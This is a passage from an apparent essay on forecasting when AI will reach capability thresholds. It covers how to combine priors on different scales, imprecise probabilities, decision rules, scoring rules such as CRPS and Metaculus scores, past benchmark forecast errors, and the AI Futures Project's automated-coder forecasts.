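The same problem arises with real forecasts. Lifland's median for the horizon of a superhuman coder was ten years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Averaging the two medians gives about five years if done in hours and about 13 months if done in logarithms. An equal mixture of their two curves has a median of about seven and a half months on any scale. This is closer to Jurkovic's figure because his curve is narrower.

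Quantile averaging nevertheless has a good record in some fields. According to *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021), it dates back to the work of Vincent, an early twentieth-century biologist, and simple versions have won several forecasting competitions. Competitions fix the scale in advance, so the problem of choosing one does not arise. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that on a given scale the two methods give the same mean, but the quantile average always has a lower variance. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this result to other measures of spread, with exceptions that rarely arise in practice.

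A narrower forecast is better only if the mixture was too wide. Cooke (2022) points out in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the variance of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts' forecasts are. Suppose one expert is sure that T is between 200 and 300 hours, and another is sure that it is between 5,000 and 5,100. The quantile average puts T between 2,600 and 2,700 hours, which both experts consider impossible. The mixture assigns a 50% probability to each expert's range.

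Cooke also compared the methods on 49 studies in which experts had answered questions with known answers. At the 5% level, a test of calibration rejected the quantile average in 28 studies and the equal-weight mixture in only two. Most of the 530 experts failed the same test individually, which suggests that many were already overconfident. Averaging their quantiles ignores how far apart their estimates are, so it is likely to make the overconfidence worse.

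Like the mixture, the normalized geometric average of the densities commutes with a change of scale. Changing the scale multiplies every prior's density by the same factor, so it multiplies their geometric average by that factor too. In hours, the three densities are proportional to 1, 1/t and 1/t², so their geometric average is proportional to 1/t. This is the log-uniform prior, so including the other two doesn't change the forecast. Geometric averaging also gives a value zero probability if any single prior does.

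A related method averages the logarithms of the odds. If one expert gives an event 1% and another gives it 10%, this yields 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average, which is 5.5%. The plain average is right for a forecaster who thinks one of the two experts has the correct probability but who has no idea which.

### What the weights mean

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes a weight as how much the person combining the forecasts trusts each source. For priors on different scales, the weight is how likely the forecaster thinks it is that the reason for using that scale is correct. Someone who believes that T depends mainly on the longest indivisible stretch of work might put 60% on hours, 30% on their logarithm and 10% on tasks per hour. These weights give a 30% chance that T is at most 1,000 hours.

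A forecaster can weight experts by how well they answer test questions. Mixtures weighted this way had the best overall score in 40 of Cooke's 49 studies, although he scored them on the same questions he had used to set the weights. Simple mixtures often beat more elaborate methods, which tend to fit past data too closely. Scales have no comparable track record, apart from whatever a forecaster can learn from a few earlier capabilities. The best justification for their weights comes from people who know why AI systems fail at the job. Equal weights also need a justification, because using them means treating the scales as equally plausible. A forecaster who publishes the separate priors lets readers apply their own weights.

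The weights also have to change as evidence arrives. Once the frontier has reached 1,000 hours without crossing the threshold, the updated weights are 61% on hours, 33% on their logarithm and 6% on tasks per hour, which gives a 20% chance of a crossing in the next doubling. Keeping the weights equal would give 32%.

A mixture of priors can make two thresholds correlated even when each prior treats them as independent. Suppose one forecaster gives each threshold a 1/3 chance of being crossed by some date, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both consider the thresholds independent. An equal mixture gives each threshold a 1/2 chance, but it gives a 5/18 chance, or about 28%, that both are crossed, instead of the 25% that independence would imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents this as a defect, since the group should respect what its members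 agree on. But the correlation is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which forecaster to trust, because if the first threshold is crossed, that is evidence for the forecaster who gave the higher chances.

### Keeping the whole set

Instead of merging the priors, a forecaster can use an imprecise probability, which represents belief as a set of distributions. The forecaster updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and reports the lowest and highest probabilities that result. For the probability that T is at most 1,000 hours, the forecaster would report 9% to 91%. Adding every mixture of the three priors to the set would not change that range.

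The set of priors contains more information than any one range. A claim holds for the whole set if it holds under every prior. Under all three priors, T is more likely than not to be below 5,100 hours, and more likely than not to be above 190 hours.

One argument for sets of priors is that a single number can't distinguish ignorance from good evidence of even odds. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, a forecaster should give 50% to heads on the next toss. The principle of indifference also gives 50% for a coin that nobody has tossed. With a set, the forecaster can give 50% for the first coin and a wide range for the second.

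In 2014, Chandler published another argument, based on the paradoxes of indifference. On this argument, someone who suspends judgement about a quantity X should treat intervals of X of the same size alike and should also suspend judgement about 1/X. No single distribution can meet both requirements, because an even spread over X is uneven over 1/X. The encyclopedia gives the example of ice in clouds, where scientists can describe the same process by how long the ice stays up or how fast it falls. The set of all distributions meets both requirements, but the probability it gives for T being at most 1,000 hours ranges from 0 to 100%. The three-member set gives a more useful range only because it leaves out most distributions.

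### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

The statistician Peter Walley found a set of priors that gives a wide range of probabilities before any data, but whose range narrows quickly as data arrive. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley (1996) considers drawing marbles from a bag without knowing what colours it contains. He argues that the probability of drawing a red marble should not depend on how many other colours we list. Laplace's rule violates this because it gives a colour seen *a* times in *n* draws a probability of (*a* + 1)/(*n* + *K*), where *K* is the number of colours listed.

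Walley's model uses Dirichlet distributions, which extend the Beta distribution from two categories to any number. Each prior in the set acts like s imaginary observations, and the set includes every way of dividing them among the categories. The lowest probability comes from putting none of them in the category of interest, and the highest from putting them all there:

lowest = a/(n + s), highest = (a + s)/(n + s)

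Neither formula includes the number of categories. Suppose that 3 of 12 earlier AI capabilities became reliable within a year of their first demonstration. With s = 2, the chance that the next one will do so is between 3/14 and 5/14, or 21% to 36%. Laplace's rule gives 29% if the categories are "within a year" and "later", but 18% if the forecaster splits "later" into nine periods. The 18% falls outside Walley's range because Laplace's rule with ten categories adds ten imaginary observations, while s = 2 adds only two.

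The value of s determines how fast the range narrows. Before any data the range is 0 to 100%, and after n observations its width is s/(n + s), so it halves after s observations. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) gives 1 or 2 as the suggested values. If s is close to zero, the range becomes too narrow after one or two observations, and if s is very large, it hardly narrows. With s = 1, the range in the invented example would be 23% to 31%.

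The model's range doesn't depend on how outcomes are categorised, but it still depends on what counts as an observation. Suppose the frontier is at 100 hours, no AI has crossed the threshold, and s = 2. If each doubling from six minutes upwards is a trial, ten have failed, and the chance of a crossing in the next doubling is between 0 and 17%. If each hour of horizon is a trial, 100 have failed, and the chance of a crossing in the next 100, which cover the same doubling, is between 0 and 75%. The model is also sensitive to recording errors. If there is even a tiny chance that outcomes are recorded wrongly, the range for the next case returns to 0 to 100%, however many cases have been observed. This is a problem for capabilities because people can disagree about when one became reliable.

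### When a set cannot learn

If a set of priors is very wide, evidence never narrows the range of probabilities it gives, a problem known as belief inertia. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes a coin of unknown bias that lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. If the set contains every possible prior, the chance of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 100%. Each prior's estimate moves towards 50%, but some priors are so concentrated near 0 or 100% that 1,000 tosses barely change their estimates.

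Excluding extreme starting points does not make the range narrow as tosses accumulate. Vallinder proves that if the set keeps every prior that starts between, say, 10% and 90% and rules out no range of biases, its range still covers everything between 10% and 90% after any number of tosses. For example, a prior that starts at 89% with the weight of a million imaginary tosses is still at 89% after the thousand real ones. Walley's model avoids this problem by fixing s, which limits how stubborn the priors can be.

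That remedy works for coins because tosses reveal how often the coin lands heads. Knowing that a threshold has not yet been crossed doesn't show how far above the frontier it lies. None of the company forecaster's three priors is stubborn, but when the frontier has reached 1,000 hours, they still give probabilities from 11% to 56% for a crossing in the next doubling. With a set of all possible priors, the range would stay at 0 to 100% wherever the frontier stood, because some priors would put all their remaining probability just above it and others far beyond it.

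The philosopher James Joyce accepts inertia in cases of extreme ignorance. He argues that someone who knows nothing about a coin also has no view on how tosses should change their opinion. Walley thought that sets containing every prior were of little practical use, but that slightly narrower sets allowed learning from evidence. Vallinder replies that narrowing the set goes beyond the evidence, which was Joyce's complaint against single priors. This objection is strong against anyone who claims that the evidence alone determines the set, but weaker against someone who only wants a more cautious summary than one number. Seamus Bradley takes a similarly modest position, arguing that some sets do better than single distributions when judged on coherence, learning and invariance together.

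A forecaster could also discard any prior that gave the evidence too low a probability. The prior that was even over tasks per hour gave only a 9% chance that AI would reach 1,000 hours without crossing the threshold. With a cut-off of 10%, the forecaster would drop it, and the range for the next doubling would shrink from 11–56% to 11–30%. But the result depends on how often the forecaster applies the cut-off. A forecaster who applied it after each doubling would never drop this prior, because each time it had given a chance of almost 50% or more that AI would complete that doubling without crossing the threshold.

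### White's coin puzzle

Learning can also widen a range, which statisticians call dilation. Roger White's best-known example, adapted here to the company's threshold T, uses a fair coin. Someone who knows T writes "at most 1,000 hours" on one side and "above 1,000 hours" on the other, putting the true statement on heads. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the chance of heads is exactly 50%.

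Suppose the coin lands with "at most 1,000 hours" showing. It has landed heads if that statement is true and tails if it is false, so the chance of heads equals the chance that T is at most 1,000 hours, which is 9% to 91%. If "above 1,000 hours" shows instead, the range is the same. The forecaster therefore knows in advance that seeing either side will widen the chance of heads from exactly 50% to that range.

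White considers this absurd, because a statement we know nothing about should not affect our view of a fair coin. It also seems to violate the Reflection Principle, which requires people's present beliefs to match what they expect to believe later. Topey agrees in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with that principle. Defenders of sets must either give a good reason to reject the principle or accept a precise probability in White's case.

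Defenders reply that each prior in the set obeys the principle. The prior that gives 91% to "at most 1,000 hours" gives heads 91% after one result and 9% after the other, which averages to 50%. The set's range is the same after either result, but the individual priors' probabilities for heads change with the result. Three people who each held one of these priors would also start in agreement and end in disagreement, without anyone making a mistake. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so the puzzle is not limited to sets of probabilities.

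These replies make dilation look reasonable, but it still has a practical drawback. The width of a range does not reliably measure how much evidence supports it. A new test result can widen a forecast if interpreting the result depends on something already in dispute, and the people who paid for the test may find their decision harder.

### Which priors belong in the set

The limits of the set are also a choice. The three scales have λ equal to 1, 0 and −1 in Box and Cox's family. Extending the set to λ between −2 and 2 widens the range for the probability that T is at most 1,000 hours from 9–91% to 1–99%. Requiring the answer not to depend on the number of categories does not settle the choice either, because Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, developed an alternative to Walley's model that also makes no assumption about that number.

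Vallinder suggests that people can't learn from evidence without assuming something beyond it, but that they can assume less with a range than with a single number. How cautious to be is then partly a matter of taste. A forecaster can at least open the choice to criticism by giving a reason for each prior in the set. The company's forecaster can cite work that can't be split up as a reason for using hours, invariance under a change of unit for using the logarithm of hours, and tolerable error rates for using tasks per hour. It is harder to think of a mechanism that would make λ = 2 natural.

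### When the disagreement affects a decision

Suppose the company can take a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5 if T is at most 1,000 hours. Not acting has an expected loss of 5 times the chance that T is that low, so the company should act if that chance exceeds 20%. The expected loss from not acting is 0.45 under the prior that is even over hours, 2.5 under the logarithmic prior and 4.5 under the prior that is even over tasks per hour, so the company should act under the last two.

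Disagreement between the priors matters only if the break-even probability lies inside the range. If the precaution cost 0.4, the break-even probability would be 8%, and the precaution would be worthwhile under all three priors. At a cost of 1, the priors lead to different decisions, but a company using a mixture of them would reject the precaution only if the hours prior had at least 73% of the weight, so it does not need exact weights to decide.

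At higher costs, the choice of decision rule matters more. One rule minimises the expected loss under a mixture. The worst-case rule finds each option's highest expected loss under any prior in the set and picks the option for which it is lowest. Minimax regret compares each option with the best option under the same prior and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The second mixture in the table uses the 60%, 30% and 10% weights from earlier.

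| Cost of the precaution | Mixture, equal weights | Mixture, 60% on hours | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| 2 | Act | Do not act | Act | Act |
| 3 | Do not act | Do not act | Act | Do not act |

Using a mixture assumes that the weights are meaningful. The worst-case rule needs no weights, but the most pessimistic prior determines its answer. With the wider 1–99% set, a company following this rule would pay up to 4.95 to avoid a possible loss of 5.

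The worst-case rule fits how many people treat unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution can explain both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. The worst-case rule explains both, because the chance of winning is 1/3 for red but could be as low as 0 for blue, and is 2/3 for "not red" but could be as low as 1/3 for "not blue".

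Minimax regret also works without weights and takes account of the cost of needless precautions. But its result can depend on options that nobody chooses. When the precaution costs 3, the rule favors doing nothing. If the company could also replace the programmers early, that option might have an expected loss of 5 under the prior that is even over hours and 1 under the prior that is even over tasks per hour. The largest regret would then be 2.5 for the precaution, 3.5 for doing nothing and 4.5 for early replacement. Adding early replacement would therefore switch the result from doing nothing to taking the precaution, even though early replacement has the largest regret of the three.

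Rules for sets can also go wrong when people make decisions one at a time. In an example adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet wins 15 if T is above 1,000 hours and loses 10 otherwise, and a second bet does the reverse. If the probability that T is above 1,000 hours ranges from 9% to 91%, each bet has a worst-case expected loss of 7.7. The worst-case rule therefore rejects each bet when it is offered alone, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga argued that no rule for sets could forbid turning down both bets, but later acknowledged that one does. A company or regulator using the worst-case rule can avoid this mistake by judging precautions against early and late arrival together.

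## Checking a prior and scoring it afterwards

A forecaster can check a prior before any AI reaches the threshold by working out what the prior implies about things that are easier to judge than a density. Once people know the outcome, they can use a scoring rule to measure how good the forecast was, but with some rules the result depends on the scale.

### Turning the prior into dates and events

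In a prior predictive check, the forecaster works out what a prior implies about observable events and considers whether they believe it. In the example of the company and its programmers, the best available horizon rises from 100 to 800 hours in the first year and reaches 6,400 hours in the second. The last column below gives the chance that a trial of a 1,000-hour AI succeeds, if a good enough AI passes four times in five.

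| Belief spread evenly over | Crossing in year 1 | Crossing in year 2 | Crossing in the three months after | Success in a 1,000-hour trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 7% | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| Logarithm of hours | 45% | 45% | 10% | 40% |
| Tasks per hour | 88% | 11% | 1% | 73% |

A prior fails this check if it implies odds at which the forecaster would refuse to bet. Under the hours prior, the chance of crossing the threshold averages 0.6% per month in the first year and 12% per month in the last three months. A forecaster who can't explain that twentyfold rise should not use the prior, even if spreading probability evenly over hours seemed like a modest assumption.

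The check also catches impossible values. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's results for the end of 2025. One of the benchmarks was RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research engineering tasks whose highest possible scores average 1.82. Some people forecast a score above that, and their written reasons suggest they had not thought about a maximum.

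*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A week before the deadline for a question about total cases in Canada, the combined forecast gave a 10% probability to fewer than 38 cases, although the count had already reached 260. This was partly because the platform did not let people assign zero probability to any range. Like total cases, the record time horizon can't fall, so a forecast of next year's record should give no probability to values below today's.

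### Changing the scale, the bins and the end points

The next step is to restate the prior on a second scale and check whether its probability is concentrated on absurd values. Suppose a forecaster wants a vague prior for a benchmark score and chooses a normal distribution over its log-odds, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. This prior gives a 65% probability that the score is below 1% or above 99%. A standard deviation of about 1.5 spreads the probability roughly evenly between 0% and 100%.

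People can miss a long tail when they see a forecast on only one scale. Metaculus asked some of the mpox questions on a logarithmic scale, and McAndrew and colleagues found that forecasts that looked reasonable on that scale had very long upper tails in plain case numbers. Eli Lifland's curve for the superhuman coder also has a long tail, with a median of ten years of human work and an average of about 11,000 years. The tail doesn't make the curve wrong, but it does make the average unusable.

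The forecaster can then test their own judgement for partition dependence by splitting and merging bins. Suppose they give "1,000 to 10,000 hours" a probability of 50%, but on another day they judge "1,000 to 3,000" and "3,000 to 10,000" separately and get a total of 57%. The extra seven points come from how they divided the range, and they need to decide which answer they can defend.

Moving the end points shows how much the forecast depends on them. The table gives the chance that the company's threshold T is at most 1,000 hours.

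| Belief spread evenly over | 100 to 10,000 hours | 100 to 100,000 hours | 10 to 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 9% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Logarithm of hours | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Tasks per hour | 91% | 90% | 99% |

The hours prior depends almost entirely on its upper end point, and the tasks-per-hour prior on its lower one. A forecaster who uses hours should therefore spend most of their effort justifying the upper end point. If they chose 10,000 hours only because it is a round number, the 9% is not much better than a guess.

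### Leaving room for "already passed" and "never"

Lowering the bottom end to 10 hours also allows for the possibility that today's 100-hour AI is already good enough. The chance of this is 1% if the prior is spread evenly over hours, 33% if it is spread evenly over their logarithm, and 90% if it is spread evenly over tasks per hour. The company still employs programmers, so few people would accept 90% without an explanation. But if nobody has run a proper trial, a probability of exactly zero is also hard to defend.

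At the other end, the test is to imagine that the frontier reaches 10,000 hours and the company still needs its programmers. All three original priors gave this a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero and produce no posterior. Putting 10% on "never on this measure" avoids that, but this probability would jump to 100% as soon as the frontier passed 10,000 hours. If the prior also has a tail above 10,000 hours, the probability of "never" can rise more gradually.

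### Testing the prior on capabilities that have arrived

A forecaster can also test the same method on earlier capabilities. In the invented data from earlier, six capabilities became reliable 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 doublings after their first demonstration. The company's range covers a hundredfold increase in the time horizon, or about 6.6 doublings. The table shows where each earlier capability would have fallen if the forecaster had spread belief evenly over a hundredfold range, starting from the horizon at its first demonstration. For example, 30% means that, under the prior, there was a 30% chance of a threshold that low or lower.

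| Doublings needed | Even over hours | Even over log hours | Even over tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 30% | 76% |
| 3 (two cases) | 7% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 15% | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | 31% | 75% | 98% |
| 7 | Outside the range | Outside the range | Outside the range |

If a prior is well calibrated, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Most of the thresholds were much lower than the hours prior predicted and higher than the tasks-per-hour prior predicted. The logarithmic prior does better, but all three would have ruled out the last capability. Six cases is a small sample, and because it includes only capabilities that AI has mastered, it leaves out those that are taking longest.

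The forecaster should define the capability before running this test. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's review of their own predictions, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red in May 2026, after several months of play. In June the newer Claude Fable finished a related game in about 50 hours, perhaps not much longer than a ten-year-old would need. The forecaster would therefore place the threshold at a different model for "can finish the game" than for "can finish it about as fast as a child".

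### Scores that depend on the scale and scores that do not

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will roll a six. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. Someone who states the true chance of 1/6 can expect a score of −0.45, compared with −0.54 for stating 5% and −0.50 for stating 30%.

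For a continuous quantity, the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the density at the outcome. Moving from a scale x to a scale y changes it to

ln p(y) = ln p(x) + ln |dx/dy|

The last term depends on the outcome and the two scales but not on the forecaster. It therefore cancels when we subtract one forecaster's score from another's, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) proves for any smooth change of scale. If T turns out to be 1,000 hours, the logarithmic prior beats the other two, which tie, by 0.77 whether we measure in hours, log hours or tasks per hour.

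The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does not have this property. It compares the whole forecast with the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[outcome ≤ x])² dx

Here F is the forecast's cumulative probability, and the bracketed term is 1 at or above the outcome and 0 below it. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the outcome (*Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, 2020).

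Suppose one person forecasts 100 hours for T, another forecasts 2,500, and the outcome is 1,000. The first forecast is closer in hours, since it is off by 900 rather than 1,500, but the second is closer in log hours, since it is off by a factor of 2.5 rather than 10. The table gives the CRPS of the three priors for the same outcome.

| Belief spread evenly over | CRPS in hours | CRPS in log₁₀ hours | CRPS in tasks per 1,000 hours |
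|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 2,482 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Logarithm of hours | 499 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Tasks per hour | 546 | 0.44 | 2.48 |

The hours prior and the tasks-per-hour prior get the same logarithmic score, but the CRPS strongly favours one when computed in hours and the other, just as strongly, when computed in tasks per hour. The CRPS still has the advantage of giving credit for being close. The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the outcome, so a forecast that narrowly misses can score as badly as one that misses by a long way.

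Epidemiologists face the same choice when they forecast case numbers. In 2023 Nikos Bosse and colleagues recommended taking the logarithm of the counts before computing the CRPS, so that the score measures relative errors and reflects how well a model predicts the growth rate. When they did this with European COVID-19 forecasts, the ranking of the models changed. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) also scores forecasts on the logarithm of cases, partly because models often produce extreme outliers while an epidemic is growing exponentially.

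For a capability threshold, a sensible scale for the CRPS is one on which errors of equal size do about equal harm. If the company mainly cares about how many months of warning it gets, and horizons double steadily, that scale is the logarithm of hours. The forecast of 100 hours is then 13 months too early, and the forecast of 2,500 hours is five months too late. The company should choose the scale before it knows the outcome, because otherwise it could pick the one that makes its favourite forecaster look best.

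*Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) makes the score independent of scale by replacing the outcome with its percentile in the expert's own forecast. This is useful for testing whether an expert is calibrated, but it can't replace the ordinary score, because a vague forecast and a precise one score the same if the outcome falls at the same percentile of each.

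Until an AI crosses the threshold, forecasters can only be scored on the probability they gave to "not yet". That probability is the same on every scale, but those who expect the highest threshold will score best until the crossing. Questions that can only be settled early in one direction also give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2030, only "yes" can end it early, so a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the figure later. Metaculus prevents this by giving a score of zero for the time between an early answer and the planned closing date.

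### How platforms build in indifference

Metaculus also publishes a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with "chance". For a continuous question, Metaculus defines chance as a flat distribution. A version of the same page from 2024 gives the formula, in which the density is measured on a range rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

Baseline score = 100 × (ln density at the outcome − ln baseline) / 2

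The baseline is 1 if the outcome can't lie outside the question's range. If it can, Metaculus puts 5% of the baseline's probability beyond each open end.

The question writer chooses the range and whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. Metaculus converts this scale to an internal range from 0 to 1, according to the documentation for its data interface, so the flat distribution is flat on the question writer's scale. Metaculus calls this baseline "impartial", but it depends on the scale just as any other use of the principle of indifference does.

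The next table shows the Baseline scores of two forecasts if T turns out to be 1,000 hours. Both forecasts cover only 100 to 10,000 hours, and the question has closed ends.

| Question's range and scale | Forecast even over log hours | Forecast even over hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000, linear | +38 | 0 |
| 100 to 10,000, logarithmic | 0 | −38 |
| 100 to 100,000, linear | +154 | +116 |
| 100 to 100,000, logarithmic | +20 | −18 |

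The same belief about the same outcome can score anywhere from 0 to +154, depending on how the question is set up, but the gap between the two forecasts' scores is always 38 points. Metaculus's Peer score, which compares forecasters with one another, therefore hardly depends on the scale. A slight dependence remains because Metaculus prevents extreme scores by adding to every forecast a small density that is flat on the question's own scale.

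A flat distribution is easier to beat when a question's range is wide. Metaculus' older *QUESTION TEMPLATE* told writers to cover the possible range of outcomes and not just the probable one. This helps keep the result inside the range, but it spreads the baseline over values that nobody expects. In an analysis of 88 settled questions about AI, Metaculus reported an average CRPS (lower is better) of 0.096 for its community and 0.172 for a flat distribution, after rescaling the ranges to run from 0 to 1. The community's forecasts were clearly informative, but the size of their lead depends partly on how wide the ranges were.

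A poor forecast can also score better than chance. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle 50% of the community's forecast for June 2023 ran from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, just below that range, but the community still received a Baseline score of +7.

### The record of benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. That month, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the record for the end of June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that this was far out in the tail of their forecast, as was the result on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Progress was also faster than expected on a benchmark for recognising actions in video, but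 slower than expected on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

The forecasters' platform explains some of this, because it limited how wide a forecast could be. Lifland, who took part, thought the limit might have mattered for MMLU, but he was fairly sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95% quantile even without it. Luck also played a role, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. The record was still about 7% the day before, so with a deadline one day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

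Forecasts improved after that surprise. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the 2023 MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was also close on several benchmarks. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts from the previous 18 months had been too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, and the general public were furthest off, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd himself forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

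The table shows these errors in percentage points and in log-odds, with a plus sign where progress was faster than the forecast.

| Benchmark and date | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.9 |
| MATH, June 2023 (Metaculus) | 76.3% | 69.6% | −6.7 | −0.3 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |
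| Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +20 | +1.0 |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September | +62 | +3.5 |

### Separating errors of scale from errors of pace

Changing the scale doesn't change a result's percentile in the forecast, or whether the result is above the forecast, as long as the new scale keeps values in the same order. Forecasts that were too low on MATH in 2022 and on FrontierMath in 2026 therefore show that the forecasters underestimated progress, but not that they should have been thinking in log-odds instead of percentage points.

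The sizes of the errors depend on the scale. The OSWorld error was almost twice as large as the SWE-bench error in points, but about the same size in log-odds. Log-odds also depend on the maximum achievable score. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench problems are faulty. If the maximum is 90%, the SWE-bench error in log-odds changes from −0.55 to −1.6.

On an ability scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, the size of an error also depends on the benchmark's slope. With the logistic link function, an error in ability is the error in log-odds divided by the slope. The two scales therefore rank errors the same way within one benchmark, but the same error in log-odds is half as large an error in ability on a benchmark with twice the slope.

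Evidence about the scale has to come from patterns across several forecasts or dates. For instance, if progress were steady in log-odds, someone extending past gains in percentage points would tend to forecast too low in the middle of the range and too high near the top. Results on MATH do not support that assumption, because progress was uneven on both scales, and slightly more so in log-odds. The record rose by 43 percentage points (2.6 in log-odds) up to June 2022 and by 19 points (0.8 in log-odds) in the following year.

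A better test would randomly assign forecasters to answer the same question on different scales. McAndrew and colleagues call for such an experiment because their own data can't isolate the effect of the scale. Relative to a simple model that expected no change, the mpox forecasts made on a logarithmic scale did better than those made on an ordinary one, but the two groups of forecasts were about different questions. The logarithmic forecasts also did well partly because the outbreak grew fast and their long upper tails included the true numbers. Forecasters may not have intended those tails, which would have worsened their scores if the outbreak had died out quickly.

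The record on benchmarks covers future scores, so it is weak evidence of where capability thresholds lie. The 2025 survey provides more direct evidence, because respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. These forecasts have a total logarithmic score of −2.15, slightly worse than the −2.08 for answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the same people had predicted the FrontierMath score to within a point.

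## A worked case: the threshold for fully automated coding

Since April 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, has repeatedly forecast when AI will take over coding at a leading AI company. Each forecast needed a prior on how capable that AI must be, and the group changed the scale of this prior over time.

The milestone changed too. The first forecast was for a superhuman coder, which had to do the work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, with 30 copies running for every human engineer. Since December 2025 the group has forecast an Automated Coder, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines as an AI that can replace the project's entire coding staff. Working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, it would have to be as productive as the human coders would be without AI. This bar is lower, so the two sets of dates are not strictly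 comparable.

### April 2025: a prior on the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic put their prior on the logarithm of the time horizon. Lifland started from his six-month threshold for real work, which had an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He converted it to ten years on METR's task suite, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years.

He adjusted upwards partly because METR's tasks come with clear feedback that real work often lacks. Also, the people METR timed were competent but not the best, and they were new to the code they worked on, so they took longer. However, METR scores some tasks more strictly than an employer would, which was a reason to adjust downwards.

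The conversion multiplied the median by 20 and made the interval much wider. If the two uncertainties are independent and both lognormal, the conversion factor alone has an 80% interval from about 0.6 to 700. Lifland was therefore slightly less sure of how METR's hours relate to hours of real work than of how much real work the job requires.

Jurkovic got a much lower figure by looking at what people can do. METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI that reached that level might outperform people at many coding tasks. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help, and that ten years was a sensible upper bound.

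The arrival date also depends on how fast horizons grow. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doublings, 45% to superexponential growth (each doubling takes 10% less time than the last), and 10% to doublings that get slower. The table shows how long horizons would take to grow from 15 minutes to each of four possible thresholds, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. These figures are an original calculation, and they leave out any speed-up from AI doing AI research and the extra time needed to make the AI fast and cheap.

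| Required horizon | Doublings | Months, steady doublings | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (low end of Lifland's interval) | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| A month and a half (Jurkovic's median) | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| Ten years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (high end of Lifland's interval) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

Lifland's interval covers more than five years of progress if the doubling time stays constant, but only 13 months if it shrinks. He wanted a fatter upper tail than a lognormal allows, but he expected growth to be so fast at horizons of several years that the change would make little difference.

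### The critique of the growth curve

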